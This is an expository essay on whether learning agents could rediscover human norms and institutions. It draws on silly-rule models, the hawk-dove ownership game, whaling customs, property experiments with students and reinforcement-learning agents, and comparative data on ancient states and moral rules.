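Köster and colleagues' extra taboo was useful as practice. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had earlier proposed that such rules are useful in a different way, by providing information. They call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, but stress that such rules are often deeply serious to the people who live by them.

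Their example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, feathers included, and keep finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows much longer than everyone else's and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the village. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only the steps that make an arrow work better would break Awá rules too, for instance by leaving the feathers unsmoked.

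Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain such rules with a model of a group that relies on its members to punish. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander who may or may not be a punisher. When the rule matters, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses but still sees whether the bystander would have punished. Anyone can leave the group and receive 0. If small losses are ignored, staying is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share.

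Suppose 60% of the group are punishers, and a member who has just lived through an upheaval also guesses 60%, but with very little confidence. The model represents her belief as 1.2 imaginary sightings of a punisher and 0.8 of a non-punisher.

- In a group with only important rules, she has one interaction and the bystander does nothing. Her estimate becomes 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.8) = 40%, and leaving starts to look sensible.
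- In a group where nine rules in ten are silly, she sees about ten bystanders in the same period. If six are punishers, her estimate is 7.2 / 12 = 60%, and only one of those ten encounters put anything at stake.

In simulations of 1,000 groups of 100 agents, about three quarters of the groups with that many silly rules survived such a shock, provided that the rules were a small burden, and the survivors kept about 50 members on average. Surviving groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. But when members were already confident about enforcement, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink and collapse.

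The argument depends on the model's assumption that a punisher punishes violations of every rule. If a neighbour who objects to the wrong feathers would not intervene in a robbery, her objections don't help anyone predict what happens in a robbery. The Awá are also an odd fit for a theory in which silly rules must take little effort to follow. Even if much of the daily arrow work is useful, carrying 402 arrows to use 9 looks like a lot of effort.

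### Table manners and dress

Etiquette fits the theory better. Holding a fork in the correct hand takes almost no effort, and using the wrong hand harms nobody. A single dinner gives a newcomer dozens of chances to see whether people notice lapses and mind them. Theft is rarer and usually happens out of sight, so villagers could go years without learning how their neighbors would respond to it.

Dress is even more visible, since anyone in the street can see whether a passer-by has covered her head and how others react. On this theory, a group has a reason to attach rules to clothes and food because people deal with both every day in front of others.

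This blurs the line between function and accident. Having some etiquette could belong to the functional core even if every rule in it is arbitrary. A learner could then rediscover the practice of policing small, visible, harmless behavior, which would meet the middle standard of rediscovery, finding the same kind of rule. It would have no reason to choose forks on the left, since a rule putting them on the right would be just as informative. Nobody has shown that a learner would rediscover even the general practice, because in both simulations the researchers set the number of pointless rules.

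Pointless rules may also serve to mark who belongs to a group. In that case, a group's manners have to differ from its neighbours', and a learner would need to know the neighbours' manners too. Some rules only look pointless. Köster and colleagues mention the custom of soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health, though the people who follow it often don't know why. A patient learner with a realistic body and enough years could discover this custom.

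Biology influences other customs without determining them. The draft of the taboo study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), cites the many cultures that treat using the right hand as polite and using the left as a sign of weakness or evil. Most people are right-handed, so the two hands were never equally likely to be favoured. Simulated people with human hands might well come to favour the right too, but agents without hands could not develop this custom.

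Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that important rules should vary between societies only when there is some cause, while silly ones can vary for any reason or none. A machine that has learned one country's rules against dangerous driving can therefore expect similar rules next door, but it can infer very little from that country's dress code. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that societies also differ substantially in their informal rules for responding to an offence, so even a learner that discovered punishment would still have to find out whether the local response is a joke, silence or a fine.

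### Acting appropriately

In 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the taboo and classifier experiments, proposed a general theory of appropriateness. On their account, people usually do what a person like them would do in the same situation, rather than weighing costs and benefits. They work out what that is from patterns they have absorbed, much as a language model completes a sentence. Sanctions maintain standards of appropriateness, which differ between the office and the family dinner, change over time and are often arbitrary.

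If that is right, having good manners mostly means having absorbed the right patterns. Agents that grow up among copies of themselves would absorb the copies' patterns and behave appropriately in a society with no humans. The theory therefore favours the view that the details have to come from human records. It does not explain how a newcomer tells the patterns a group enforces from mere habits.

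Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested that ability, though not the theory itself. They used language models, which have learned from huge amounts of human text, but chose rules the models were unlikely to have read about. A small model joined two others answering difficult exam questions, and it did better when the other two shared their reasoning. Those two replied "No response." unless the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". The researchers set all 48 rules, taking some from an existing test of how well language models follow instructions, so the newcomer only had to discover them.

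The newcomer mostly failed when it had only a memory of its last ten debates, even with a Claude Sonnet model. It did much better with an extra component that analyzed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, although the results varied a lot between rules and models.

Then Wynn and colleagues gave individual group members harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as including a particular symbol in every message. The newcomer copied those as well, and the set-ups that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the component wrote down the rule as it had inferred it, combining the one enforced symbol with three irrelevant habits. Components designed to pay attention to sanctions still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

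Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think that is how things are supposed to be done, but preschoolers copy less when doing so has a downside. The models did not cut back in this way. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The strongest model for the extra component then lost more than half of both its accuracy and its rule-following. The newcomer itself had only about 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better, but Wynn and colleagues doubt that scale alone explains the failure. They suggest building systems that test whether a message would still have drawn a penalty without a given habit.

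## Property: who owns what, and by which rule

A group can punish theft only once its members agree on what belongs to whom. They can reach that agreement without police, and perhaps even without speech. Biologists use a simple game-theory model to show how two animals, or two people, could come to respect possession just because fighting is dangerous.

### Owners and intruders

In the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous, two individuals want the same prize, worth 2 points to either of them. Each chooses to fight or to yield. If both yield, they share the prize. If both fight, each is equally likely to win it or to get hurt and lose 4 points, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

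| | B fights | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by fighting an opponent who yields (2 points instead of 1) and by yielding to one who fights (0 instead of −1). If nothing distinguishes the two players, the population settles at fighting half the time. Both choices then earn 0.5 points on average, and a quarter of all meetings end in a fight.

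Now suppose both can see who got there first, and each is the first arrival half the time. If everyone fights for what they hold and yields over what others hold, nobody ever gets hurt, and each averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Anyone who tries something else among them does worse:

- Someone who always fights gets 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, an average of 0.5.
- Someone who always yields gets 1 as owner and 0 as intruder, also 0.5.
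- Someone who yields as owner and fights as intruder gets 1 and −1, an average of 0.

So "owner fights, intruder yields" is stable, but so is the reverse. If everyone follows "intruder fights, owner yields", each again averages 1, and those who deviate earn the same 0.5, 0.5 and 0. By the same symmetry argument that applied to driving on the left or right, about half of all societies should require owners to give up their property to anyone who tries to take it.

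Almost everywhere, people let owners keep what they have, and so do many animals. One likely reason is that a thing is usually worth more to its owner, who has learned where the food is or has already done the digging. Suppose it is worth 3 to the owner and still 2 to the intruder. Both rules remain stable, but in a mixed population the owner's rule now takes over if more than 37.5% of people follow it at the start, instead of 50%. If the thing is worth more than 4 to the owner, the reverse rule is no longer stable, because an owner who is certain to face a fight still gains on average by fighting.

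Under the reverse rule, nobody keeps anything, because whoever takes the coat becomes its owner and has to give it to the next person who wants it. This is the rule's worst feature, and it also can't be seen in a single meeting. If there is a one-in-ten chance each day that somebody claims a field, a farmer whose crop needs thirty days to ripen has about a 4% chance of still holding the field at harvest, so few people would plant.

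"Owner" and "intruder" are therefore not interchangeable the way left and right are, and the rule that owners win is much less arbitrary than it appears in the game. Agents that start from random behaviour in a world where things take time to use should arrive at this rule in most runs. But in the game both parties can see who the owner is, and with a wounded whale that is not obvious.

### Who owns a harpooned whale

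If a crew harpooned a whale, the line snapped, and another ship killed the animal two days later with the first crew's harpoon still in it, both crews had a claim. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, the legal scholar Ellickson (1989) studied how whalers settled such disputes, mainly between 1750 and 1870. One whale could be worth more than $2,000, about three times what an average American family earned in a year.

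No government gave the whalers their rules. In about a dozen English and American court cases over whale carcasses, judges deferred to the whalers' customs wherever the parties could prove them. Those customs differed from place to place:

| Where | Who got the whale | Conditions there |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | The boat whose line was attached to it ("fast-fish") | Right whales are slow and docile, so lines usually held |
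| Many American sperm-whale grounds | The crew whose harpoon first stuck, as long as it kept up the chase ("iron holds the whale") | Sperm whales dive deep and fight, and crews often tied the line to a float instead of the boat |
| Galápagos | Half to the crew that attached a float, half to the crew that caught the whale | Whales came in large schools, so early arrivals could tag many for later ships to kill |
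| Cape Cod | The killer, who paid the finder a small reward | Crews killed finbacks from a distance with explosive lances, and the bodies sank and washed ashore days later |

Ellickson explains the pattern by supposing that close-knit groups develop rules that limit the combined losses from disputes and from worthwhile hunting that nobody does because somebody else would get the benefit. The Greenland rule was easy to apply because it depended only on whether a line connected the boat to the whale. The American rule required a judgement about whether the first crew was still in pursuit, but it encouraged crews to harpoon whales they could not safely stay tied to.

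Whalers were close-knit despite working on every ocean. Captains came from a few small ports, visited each other's ships at sea, and could expect gossip about their conduct to reach home.

Ellickson also lists rules that whalers never adopted. If a whale had belonged to whoever held the carcass, a crew could have let others do the dangerous work, then attached a thicker rope and pulled the whale away. If the first ship to lower a boat had gained exclusive rights, every captain would have lowered boats too early. Ellickson concedes that his theory might not predict the exact rule in a given fishery, but thinks it can identify many rules that won't appear. A learner could plausibly have the same limit, since enough simulated hunting could eliminate the bad rules and still leave several good ones.

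Ellickson admits that explanations made after the fact can be too neat. If the species of whale determined the rule, crews should have used one rule for right whales and another for sperm whales in every fishery, but each fishery had a single rule. He suggests that having only one was simpler to administer. The whalers also killed so many whales that they had to keep moving to more distant seas, so their rules enriched them for a while at the expense of everyone who came later.

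Deal (2011), a historian, argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* that the court in the best-known case, Swift v. Gifford, misunderstood whaling practice, and that legal scholars then took its account as proof that the North Pacific fleet had a single standard. In his view, whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, between Siberia and Japan, settled disputes case by case, using common sense. Ellickson himself doubted that the American rule was as universal as the parties in Swift had agreed.

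A dispute that reached a court in Hawaii in 1863 seems to fit Deal's account better. The crew of the *Richmond* killed a whale that the *Oregon* had badly wounded and was about to lose. They gave up the carcass and asked for half, the *Oregon*'s captain refused, and the court split the whale evenly. If Deal is right, a sufficiently close-knit community may not need a settled rule, and a learner's solution to the same problem might not include one either.

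### Students hunting circles

Ellickson had only one history of whaling to study. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) created 24 experimental ones. They had 144 students steer stick figures around a screen and throw lines at moving white circles. The circles stood in for whales, which the instructions did not mention.

In the first experiments, a circle was worth a dollar to a player who caught it alone. If several players caught the same circle, each got a dollar divided by the square of the number of players, so two players got 25 cents each and the other 50 cents was lost. Between hunts, players could chat, send each other money or circles, and buy lines. A plain line cost 10 cents and a coloured one cost 20. The coloured line was no better at catching circles, but it dyed the circle the thrower's colour. It was worth the extra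 money only to a player who hoped others would respect a claim to a circle that got away.

Six groups of six players hunted slow circles, and six groups hunted fast ones. A first line caught a slow circle 75% of the time and a fast one 25% of the time. Players practised in pairs before the groups merged. Wilson and colleagues expected the fast-fish rule to emerge for slow circles and the iron-holds-the-whale rule for fast ones.

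Only three of these 12 groups settled on a rule that most players followed, and all three hunted slow circles. In each of the three, someone had proposed the fast-fish rule in the chat, once in the words "first tagged first served". Over the last six rounds, these groups averaged 1.8 strikes per round on circles that someone else had already hooked, compared with 8.0 in the other three slow-circle groups. The six fast-circle groups averaged 4.3, after an adjustment for the harder catch. All six used plain lines more than coloured ones, contrary to the prediction.

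Plain lines, however, are weak evidence for the fast-fish rule. The researchers counted a plain line thrown at a free, undyed circle as following the rule, but a player with no rule would also buy a plain line because it is cheaper.

Wilson and colleagues then added selection, which their earlier experiment had left out. A long process had weeded out whalers who wouldn't respect the customs, while the students were a random mix who could not leave. The researchers recruited 12 students per session, observed them in pairs, and put the three pairs whose members interfered with each other least into one group and the other three into another. The students didn't know about the sorting.

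When the circles were slow, polite groups averaged 9.3 interfering strikes over six rounds and rude groups averaged 29.3. The gap is large, but with six groups of each kind, the statistical evidence for it is modest. In five of the six polite groups, more than 80% of the non-interfering throws fitted the fast-fish rule. One of the rude groups also settled down eventually.

Then the circles sped up without warning. Across the polite groups, interfering strikes started to rise again, which supports the idea that a rule suited to slow prey works less well for fast prey. But the groups did not adopt the other rule, and coloured lines were about as common as before. Wilson and colleagues think these groups may have been moving towards it. The groups had about half an hour, which is a short time for a custom to change.

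The experiment therefore supports half of Ellickson's account, but it doesn't test learning from scratch, because the students already had a concept of property. They accused each other of stealing, and one group agreed that there should be no pirates. They still had to work out which actions counted as stealing a circle, and they didn't always agree. In one polite group, a player called Green dyed a circle but lost it, and a player called Teal caught it. Green demanded half. Teal replied that Green had lost it, and gave Green nothing.

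### Two workable rules for a fox

In 1805, New York's Supreme Court of Judicature heard a dispute much like Green and Teal's, *Pierson v Post*. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when a man named Pierson killed it and took it away. The court had to decide whether the chase had given Post any right to the fox. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's lawyer argued that hot pursuit was enough, and Pierson's lawyer argued that a hunter had to take physical possession.

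The majority sided with Pierson. Judge Daniel Tompkins cited ancient precedents and also gave the practical reason that letting mere pursuers sue would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation" (opinion, via the legal database Counsel Stack). He conceded that Pierson might have been discourteous, but found no injury the law could remedy.

Henry Brockholst Livingston dissented. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who was within reach of it or had a "reasonable prospect" of taking it. He also argued that killing foxes helps farmers, which is a reason to reward the effort of hunting them (Justia, *Pierson v. Post*).

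The two judges were weighing the same considerations as Ellickson's whalers. Tompkins's rule is easier to apply, but Livingston's does more to encourage the chase. Whalers used neither a bare possession rule nor a reasonable-prospect rule, perhaps because a whale was worth so much more than a fox. Giving a fox to the wrong person does little harm, so a clear rule is attractive. When a whale was worth three years' income, it made sense to accept a somewhat vaguer rule that gave better incentives.

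A learner could simulate a million fox hunts to find out which rule kills more foxes and which causes more disputes, but not how many extra disputes are acceptable for each additional fox killed, because that depends on what a society cares about. Once judges have chosen a rule, hunters can plan around it, which is another reason to keep it. That reason would have supported Livingston's rule equally well if one or two more judges had agreed with him.

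### Property among thieves

Foxes and circles belong to nobody at first, unlike goods that people make. The economists Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson studied how people come to respect ownership of such goods. Their experiments developed from a game with red and blue goods in which participants have to build a market from scratch, as Wilson explains in the interview *Property Species*.

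In the experiment that Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) report in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, people could specialise, trade, or freely take each other's goods, and there was no outside enforcement. Only some groups established property. Their members organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone benefits from not stealing, and then acted accordingly. When the researchers offered people ways to protect their own goods, outcomes got worse on average. In a later paper on whaling, Wilson and colleagues describe the disorder in these communities as "rampant".

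Failure to enforce property rights can also have lasting effects. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance Trade*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, reports an experiment in which participants in three separate villages had to build a trading network to import a good available only abroad. The researchers gave each group one of two histories. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to build the relationships that the trade needed. All the groups faced the same problem and the same possible profits, so this is direct evidence that an institution can depend on what happened earlier.

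People can sometimes work out how to share resources without being given a rule. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), participants could give resources, try to take them, or defend them. Many started by taking, but over time they moved to voluntary giving in return for later gifts, which the instructions had not suggested.

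*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* directly compared people with software agents that returned favours and learned by hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve results. The study fitted the agents to the behaviour of people whose property was secure, then used them to predict what people would do once theft was possible. The predictions failed because, in five of six sessions, people developed "mutual taking", in which two people exchanged goods by taking them from each other. When the agents were given this option, they adopted it and behaved like people again.

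So these agents could follow the convention but couldn't invent it. They were simple learners, and stronger ones might have explored more widely. Still, people came to the experiment with a lifetime of buying, lending and swapping, and it is hard to know how much of their inventiveness came from that.

### An orchard with a time-out beam

Reinforcement learners trained from scratch have no such experience. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve of them in a small world where each earned points only by collecting apples. A collected apple could grow back only if others remained nearby, with a 10% chance per step when there were more than four. A patch that agents had stripped therefore stayed bare until the game restarted, which it did every 1,000 steps.

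Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Nobody gained or lost points from the hit itself, but the target missed a chance to collect apples and the shooter spent time aiming.

At first the agents wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard early in each game. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as much as they had while wandering at random. From about game 1,500 they learned to shoot each other over the last apples, and later over plentiful ones too. The harvest then recovered because some agents were always out of action, which left fewer picking at any one time.

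This fighting had a useful side effect, but it was not yet property. To see whether agents would claim land, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve. It learned to patrol a small territory, drive others out, and leave enough apples there to keep the supply growing. The other eleven exhausted the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more than they did. This reproduces a standard economic argument for private property, that an owner who can exclude others has a reason to look after a resource.

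The researchers then armed all twelve agents and added walls to create four enclosed regions. If a region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time. When one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. Extra entrances or an open map removed the advantage. Whether these agents developed exclusive territories depended on the map's layout.

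Perolat and colleagues trained the agents without human data and did not supply the idea of a territory, so this is good evidence that learners can discover exclusion. People playing a similar game in the laboratory had also divided it into territories. But the agents learned only part of the owner's convention in the hawk-dove game. Agents fought for what they held, and intruders mostly stayed out because they got shot. The experiment doesn't show that agents respected a territory whose holder was away.

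The agents would have had difficulty doing so. Each one saw itself as blue and all the others as red, so it couldn't tell whether the agent in the corner was the usual holder or a rival. Perolat and colleagues point out that the agents also had no way to talk or bargain.

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to produce and barter goods, and their prices moved with supply and demand as economics textbooks predict. The agents discovered these prices, since nobody told them what an apple was worth. But the researchers designed and varied the bartering actions, and by letting agents offer one good in return for another, they already assumed that each agent had something of its own to offer.

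The agents in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had no such action. They learned to exchange resources by dropping them and picking them up, helped by a campfire that kept them in one place for long periods. They also learned to avoid being cheated by their exchange partner, though a third agent could sometimes still steal the goods. This is closer to mutual taking among the students, and it suggests that learners can develop a form of trade from basic actions if they spend enough time together.

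### From holding a thing to owning it

A person who holds a thing and can keep others off it has possession. Owning it usually involves much more. Title is a claim that survives when the owner is somewhere else. Owners can transfer it by sale or gift, heirs can receive it when the owner dies, and an official record can register it. The experiments produced these elements very unevenly:

| Element | What appeared in the experiments |
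|---|---|
| **Possession** | Perolat and colleagues' agents held territories by force, and some student groups left hooked circles alone |
| **Title** | Some students dyed circles to mark a claim, with little sign that others honoured it after the circle escaped |
| **Transfer** | Students traded goods, and trained agents exchanged them through a barter action or by dropping them |
| **Inheritance** | None |
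| **Registration** | None |

Real whalers had a simple form of title. A crew that planted a waif, a pole with a small flag, in a dead whale could chase another whale and keep its claim to the first if it returned within a reasonable time. Other crews that honoured the flag gave up a valuable, unguarded carcass. In the student experiments, title would have required players to hand circles or money to whoever had dyed a circle first, and few did. The three orderly groups among the first 12 transferred nothing.

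Ideas need ownership rules even more than physical goods do, because no one can stand guard over an idea. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), when Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson protected intellectual property in an experiment, some participants began to specialise in creating knowledge that others could use. The experimenters supplied the protection, so this is evidence of how people use intellectual property once they have it, not of how they would invent it.

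*The primacy of property; or, the subordination of property rights* (Wilson, 2022) argues that a shared custom of treating things as someone's comes before property rights and makes them possible. Lawyers often describe ownership instead as a collection of rights, such as the right to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. If Wilson is right, an agent that shoots every visitor to the orchard has not acquired a right to exclude, to which it could add the other rights one at a time. To have any of these rights, it would need a community in which others also see the orchard as its own.

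Inheritance couldn't have appeared in the orchard, because no agent there died or had children, and every game started with fresh apples. If a designer added death, children and lasting property, the agents would scramble for each dead owner's field, because the plain convention of the hawk-dove game gives it to whoever gets there first. Almost any rule that settles the heir in advance would prevent this. The eldest child could take everything, the children could take equal shares, or the field could return to the village. Some rules have drawbacks, such as equal shares dividing farms into smaller and smaller plots, but several would work, and learners in separate runs might well settle on different ones.

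Registration needs more than the experimenters provided. Wilson and colleagues' software listed every transfer in the chat room, where all six players could read it, but the players didn't create that record or need it to prove a claim. A land register is useful when owners live far away and buyers don't know them, because it lets a buyer check that the seller owns the field. To see whether agents would invent one, a designer would have to give them lasting claims, absent owners, dishonest sellers, and something to write on. English law goes further and splits ownership through the trust, in which one person holds property for the benefit of another.

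## Law and government in societies that developed apart

Comparing societies that had little or no contact is the closest substitute for rerunning English history to see whether the trust would appear again. If two such societies developed the same institution, copying can't explain it, so the institution probably met a need that both had.

The Americas before 1492 are the best case of societies that developed apart. People reached them from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, long before cities or taxes existed. Norse sailors landed in Newfoundland about a thousand years ago but had no known effect on how Americans governed themselves. The first Americans didn't learn from scratch, since they brought language, human instincts and presumably customs about family and gifts. But their descendants had to work out taxes and courts without help from Eurasia.

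### Rulers, tribute and cacao beans

Much of the law and government in the two largest American empires of about 1500 CE resembled that of Mesopotamia under King Hammurabi, around 1750 BCE. The table compares the three.

| | Mesopotamia | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruler** | A king | A king whom leading nobles chose from the royal family | A king who claimed descent from the sun |
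| **Revenue** | Grain, animals and labour | Cloth, food, luxuries and labour | Mostly labour |
| **Disputes** | Judges and local assemblies | Appointed judges | Officials who also ran the district |
| **Religion** | Temples with priests | Temples with priests | Temples with priests |
| **Money** | Silver by weight, and grain | Cacao beans and cotton cloaks | No general money |
| **Records** | Full writing | Pictures, with some signs for sounds | Knotted cords |

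The first four rows are good evidence that similar problems produce similar kinds of institutions. The Spanish conquerors found the Aztec tribute system familiar enough to take over. But much of what historians know about Aztec and Inca courts comes from accounts that Spaniards and Christian-educated nobles wrote after the conquest, and these writers may have made the courts sound more European than they were.

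Money and writing varied more. The Inca governed perhaps ten million people without coins, by requiring households to work for the state and feeding armies and workers from state storehouses. All these states kept accounts, but only some had a script. The Maya, with no Old World model, invented one that could record any sentence. Inca officials used khipus, cords whose knots stood for numbers in base ten, and scholars still disagree about whether some khipus also recorded words.

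Babylonian and Aztec law both set penalties by rank, but high rank could have different effects. Hammurabi's laws gave more protection to high-ranking victims: a gentleman who blinded another gentleman lost his own eye, but he could pay silver if the victim was a commoner. Aztec law could punish high-ranking offenders more harshly. According to colonial accounts, judges could execute a noble for being drunk once, while a commoner's first offense was punished by shaving his head in public.

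### One dimension of complexity

Researchers who compare three famous empires choose their own cases. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, tried to avoid this by using a database called Seshat. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each, one where centralised states had appeared early, one where they had appeared late and one in between. For each place they listed the independent political units, from villages to empires, that occupied it at each century mark from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. This gave 414 societies.

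Research assistants, guided by historians and archaeologists, then coded 51 variables for each society. The researchers combined these into nine measures: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of texts, and money. The government measure, for example, covers whether a society had professional judges, bureaucrats and court buildings.

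Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation between cases. The best combination of the nine measures would capture about 11% of the variation if they were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. Turchin and colleagues found 77.2%. When every pair of measures has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 8r)/9, so 77.2% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, and money was the least correlated with the other measures. The researchers had expected two dimensions, one for scale and one for everything else.

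A second test comes closer to rerunning history. The researchers set one world region aside, learned from the other nine how the measures are related, and used those relationships to predict each measure in the excluded region from that region's other eight measures. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Region predicted | Median score | Lowest score | Societies |
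|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.91 | 0.79 | 11 |
| South America | 0.74 | −24.57 | 5 |
| East Asia | 0.70 | 0.30 | 34 |
| Europe | 0.53 | −0.31 | 43 |
| Southeast Asia | 0.08 | −4.27 | 8 |

North America was the easiest region to predict, although several of its societies had developed without any Old World contact. Predictions for South America were badly wrong on one measure. The sample there had only five societies, so a single unusual one could have caused the error, and an empire without coins or a script is an obvious candidate.

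Turchin and colleagues think the measures are correlated because they depend on each other. Earlier work found that bureaucracies tend to appear around the time a state first controls land more than a day's round trip from its capital. Any government whose officials travel on foot faces this limit, and a simulated society with realistic distances would too.

The variables are deliberately broad to avoid favouring Western forms of government. For example, a society scores for having professional judges, whatever law they apply. So the 77.2% supports the claim that societies develop the same kinds of institution, but it can't show whether they develop the same particular ones.

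The coding is open to criticism because it involved many subjective judgements, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge, and about 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were missing. Dropping incomplete cases would have removed almost half the data, so they filled the gaps many times over with plausible values. Those values reflect patterns in the better-known societies, which makes it hard to discover that a poorly known society broke the pattern. Several of the same researchers also used Seshat in 2019 to argue that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of large societies. They retracted the paper in 2021 after critics showed that it had counted missing evidence as absence.

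Some archaeologists also object that measures like these favour size and hierarchy and overlook societies that share power widely. The Aranda of Australia have complicated marriage rules, but none of the nine measures counts these rules. The 414 societies are not independent cases, because neighbours copied each other and later states inherited from earlier ones.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

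States leave ruins and accounts, but we know about moral rules mostly from what observers wrote down. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, spread over six world regions to limit the number that were closely related. The paper's theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, including respect for prior possession, the owner's rule from the hawk-dove game.

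The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two researchers judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Kappa measures agreement between coders, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Agreement between coders |
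|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 0.14 |

The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed. Of 962 final observations, 961 were positive. The exception was one observer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other passages about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

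This is strong evidence against the idea that societies can approve of anything. Penalties can hold almost any rule in place, as Boyd and Richerson showed, but none of these 60 societies was found to condemn helping one's family. It is weaker evidence that all seven rules exist everywhere, since evidence was found for only 4.4 of them in the average society. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to thin records, because societies with more paragraphs in the records also showed more of the rules.

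The method recorded whether a rule was present, but not how strongly people held it or whom it covered, so it missed most of the differences between societies' rules. The researchers noticed considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, but did not code it. A society with slaves and a society without them could therefore both count as respecting property.

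The codebook also classified "adopting local conventions" as helping one's group, and using the proper forms of address as respecting superiors. A bow in Osaka and a handshake in London therefore count as two observations of the same universal rule. This is a reasonable way to test whether people value fitting in, but it removes the arbitrary part of each custom from the data.

Another gap is how societies resolve conflicts between rules. In a comment published with the paper, the philosopher David Wong points to Confucius, who said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Both would have approved of loyalty to family, so a judge couldn't decide what to do with the son from a list of shared values.

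Other commentators doubted the theory. Smith and Kurzban pointed to rules that seem to block cooperation, such as bans on selling one's own kidney. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to split the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what finding would count against the theory, since it allows people to condemn a cooperative act that interferes with some larger cooperation. Curry and colleagues explained the Chuuk thieves in much this way, as a case where admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property.

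The people in all 60 societies also share an evolutionary history. Curry and colleagues think that evolved instincts and cultural inventions both contribute to morality, and the survey can't separate their effects. If people everywhere favour their kin because they evolved to, agents without kin would have no reason to rediscover that rule.

### Why courts improve more slowly than bows

Even if institutions start out arbitrary, centuries of small improvements might push them all towards the same design. Tools seem to improve this way. In one experiment, successive groups of participants adjusted weights on a wheel's four spokes to make it roll faster. The wheels kept getting faster, although the participants still had little understanding of why.

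Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, argue that institutions probably can't improve as effectively as material technologies, mainly because the value of a rule depends on how many others follow it. A hunter with a better bow brings home more meat even if nobody copies him, while a villager who follows a better inheritance rule alone gains nothing. In the greeting example described earlier, bowing was worth twice as much as shaking hands but still lost unless more than a third of people were already bowing.

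Chance can carry a small group over such a threshold, but rarely a large one. Suppose a new custom catches on once more than a third of a group tries it at once, and each person tries it 5% of the time. In a group of six, at least three must try it together, which happens about once in 450 attempts. In a group of 60, at least 21 must, which happens less than once in a trillion attempts. Larger groups therefore need leaders, or a neighbour whose success they can see.

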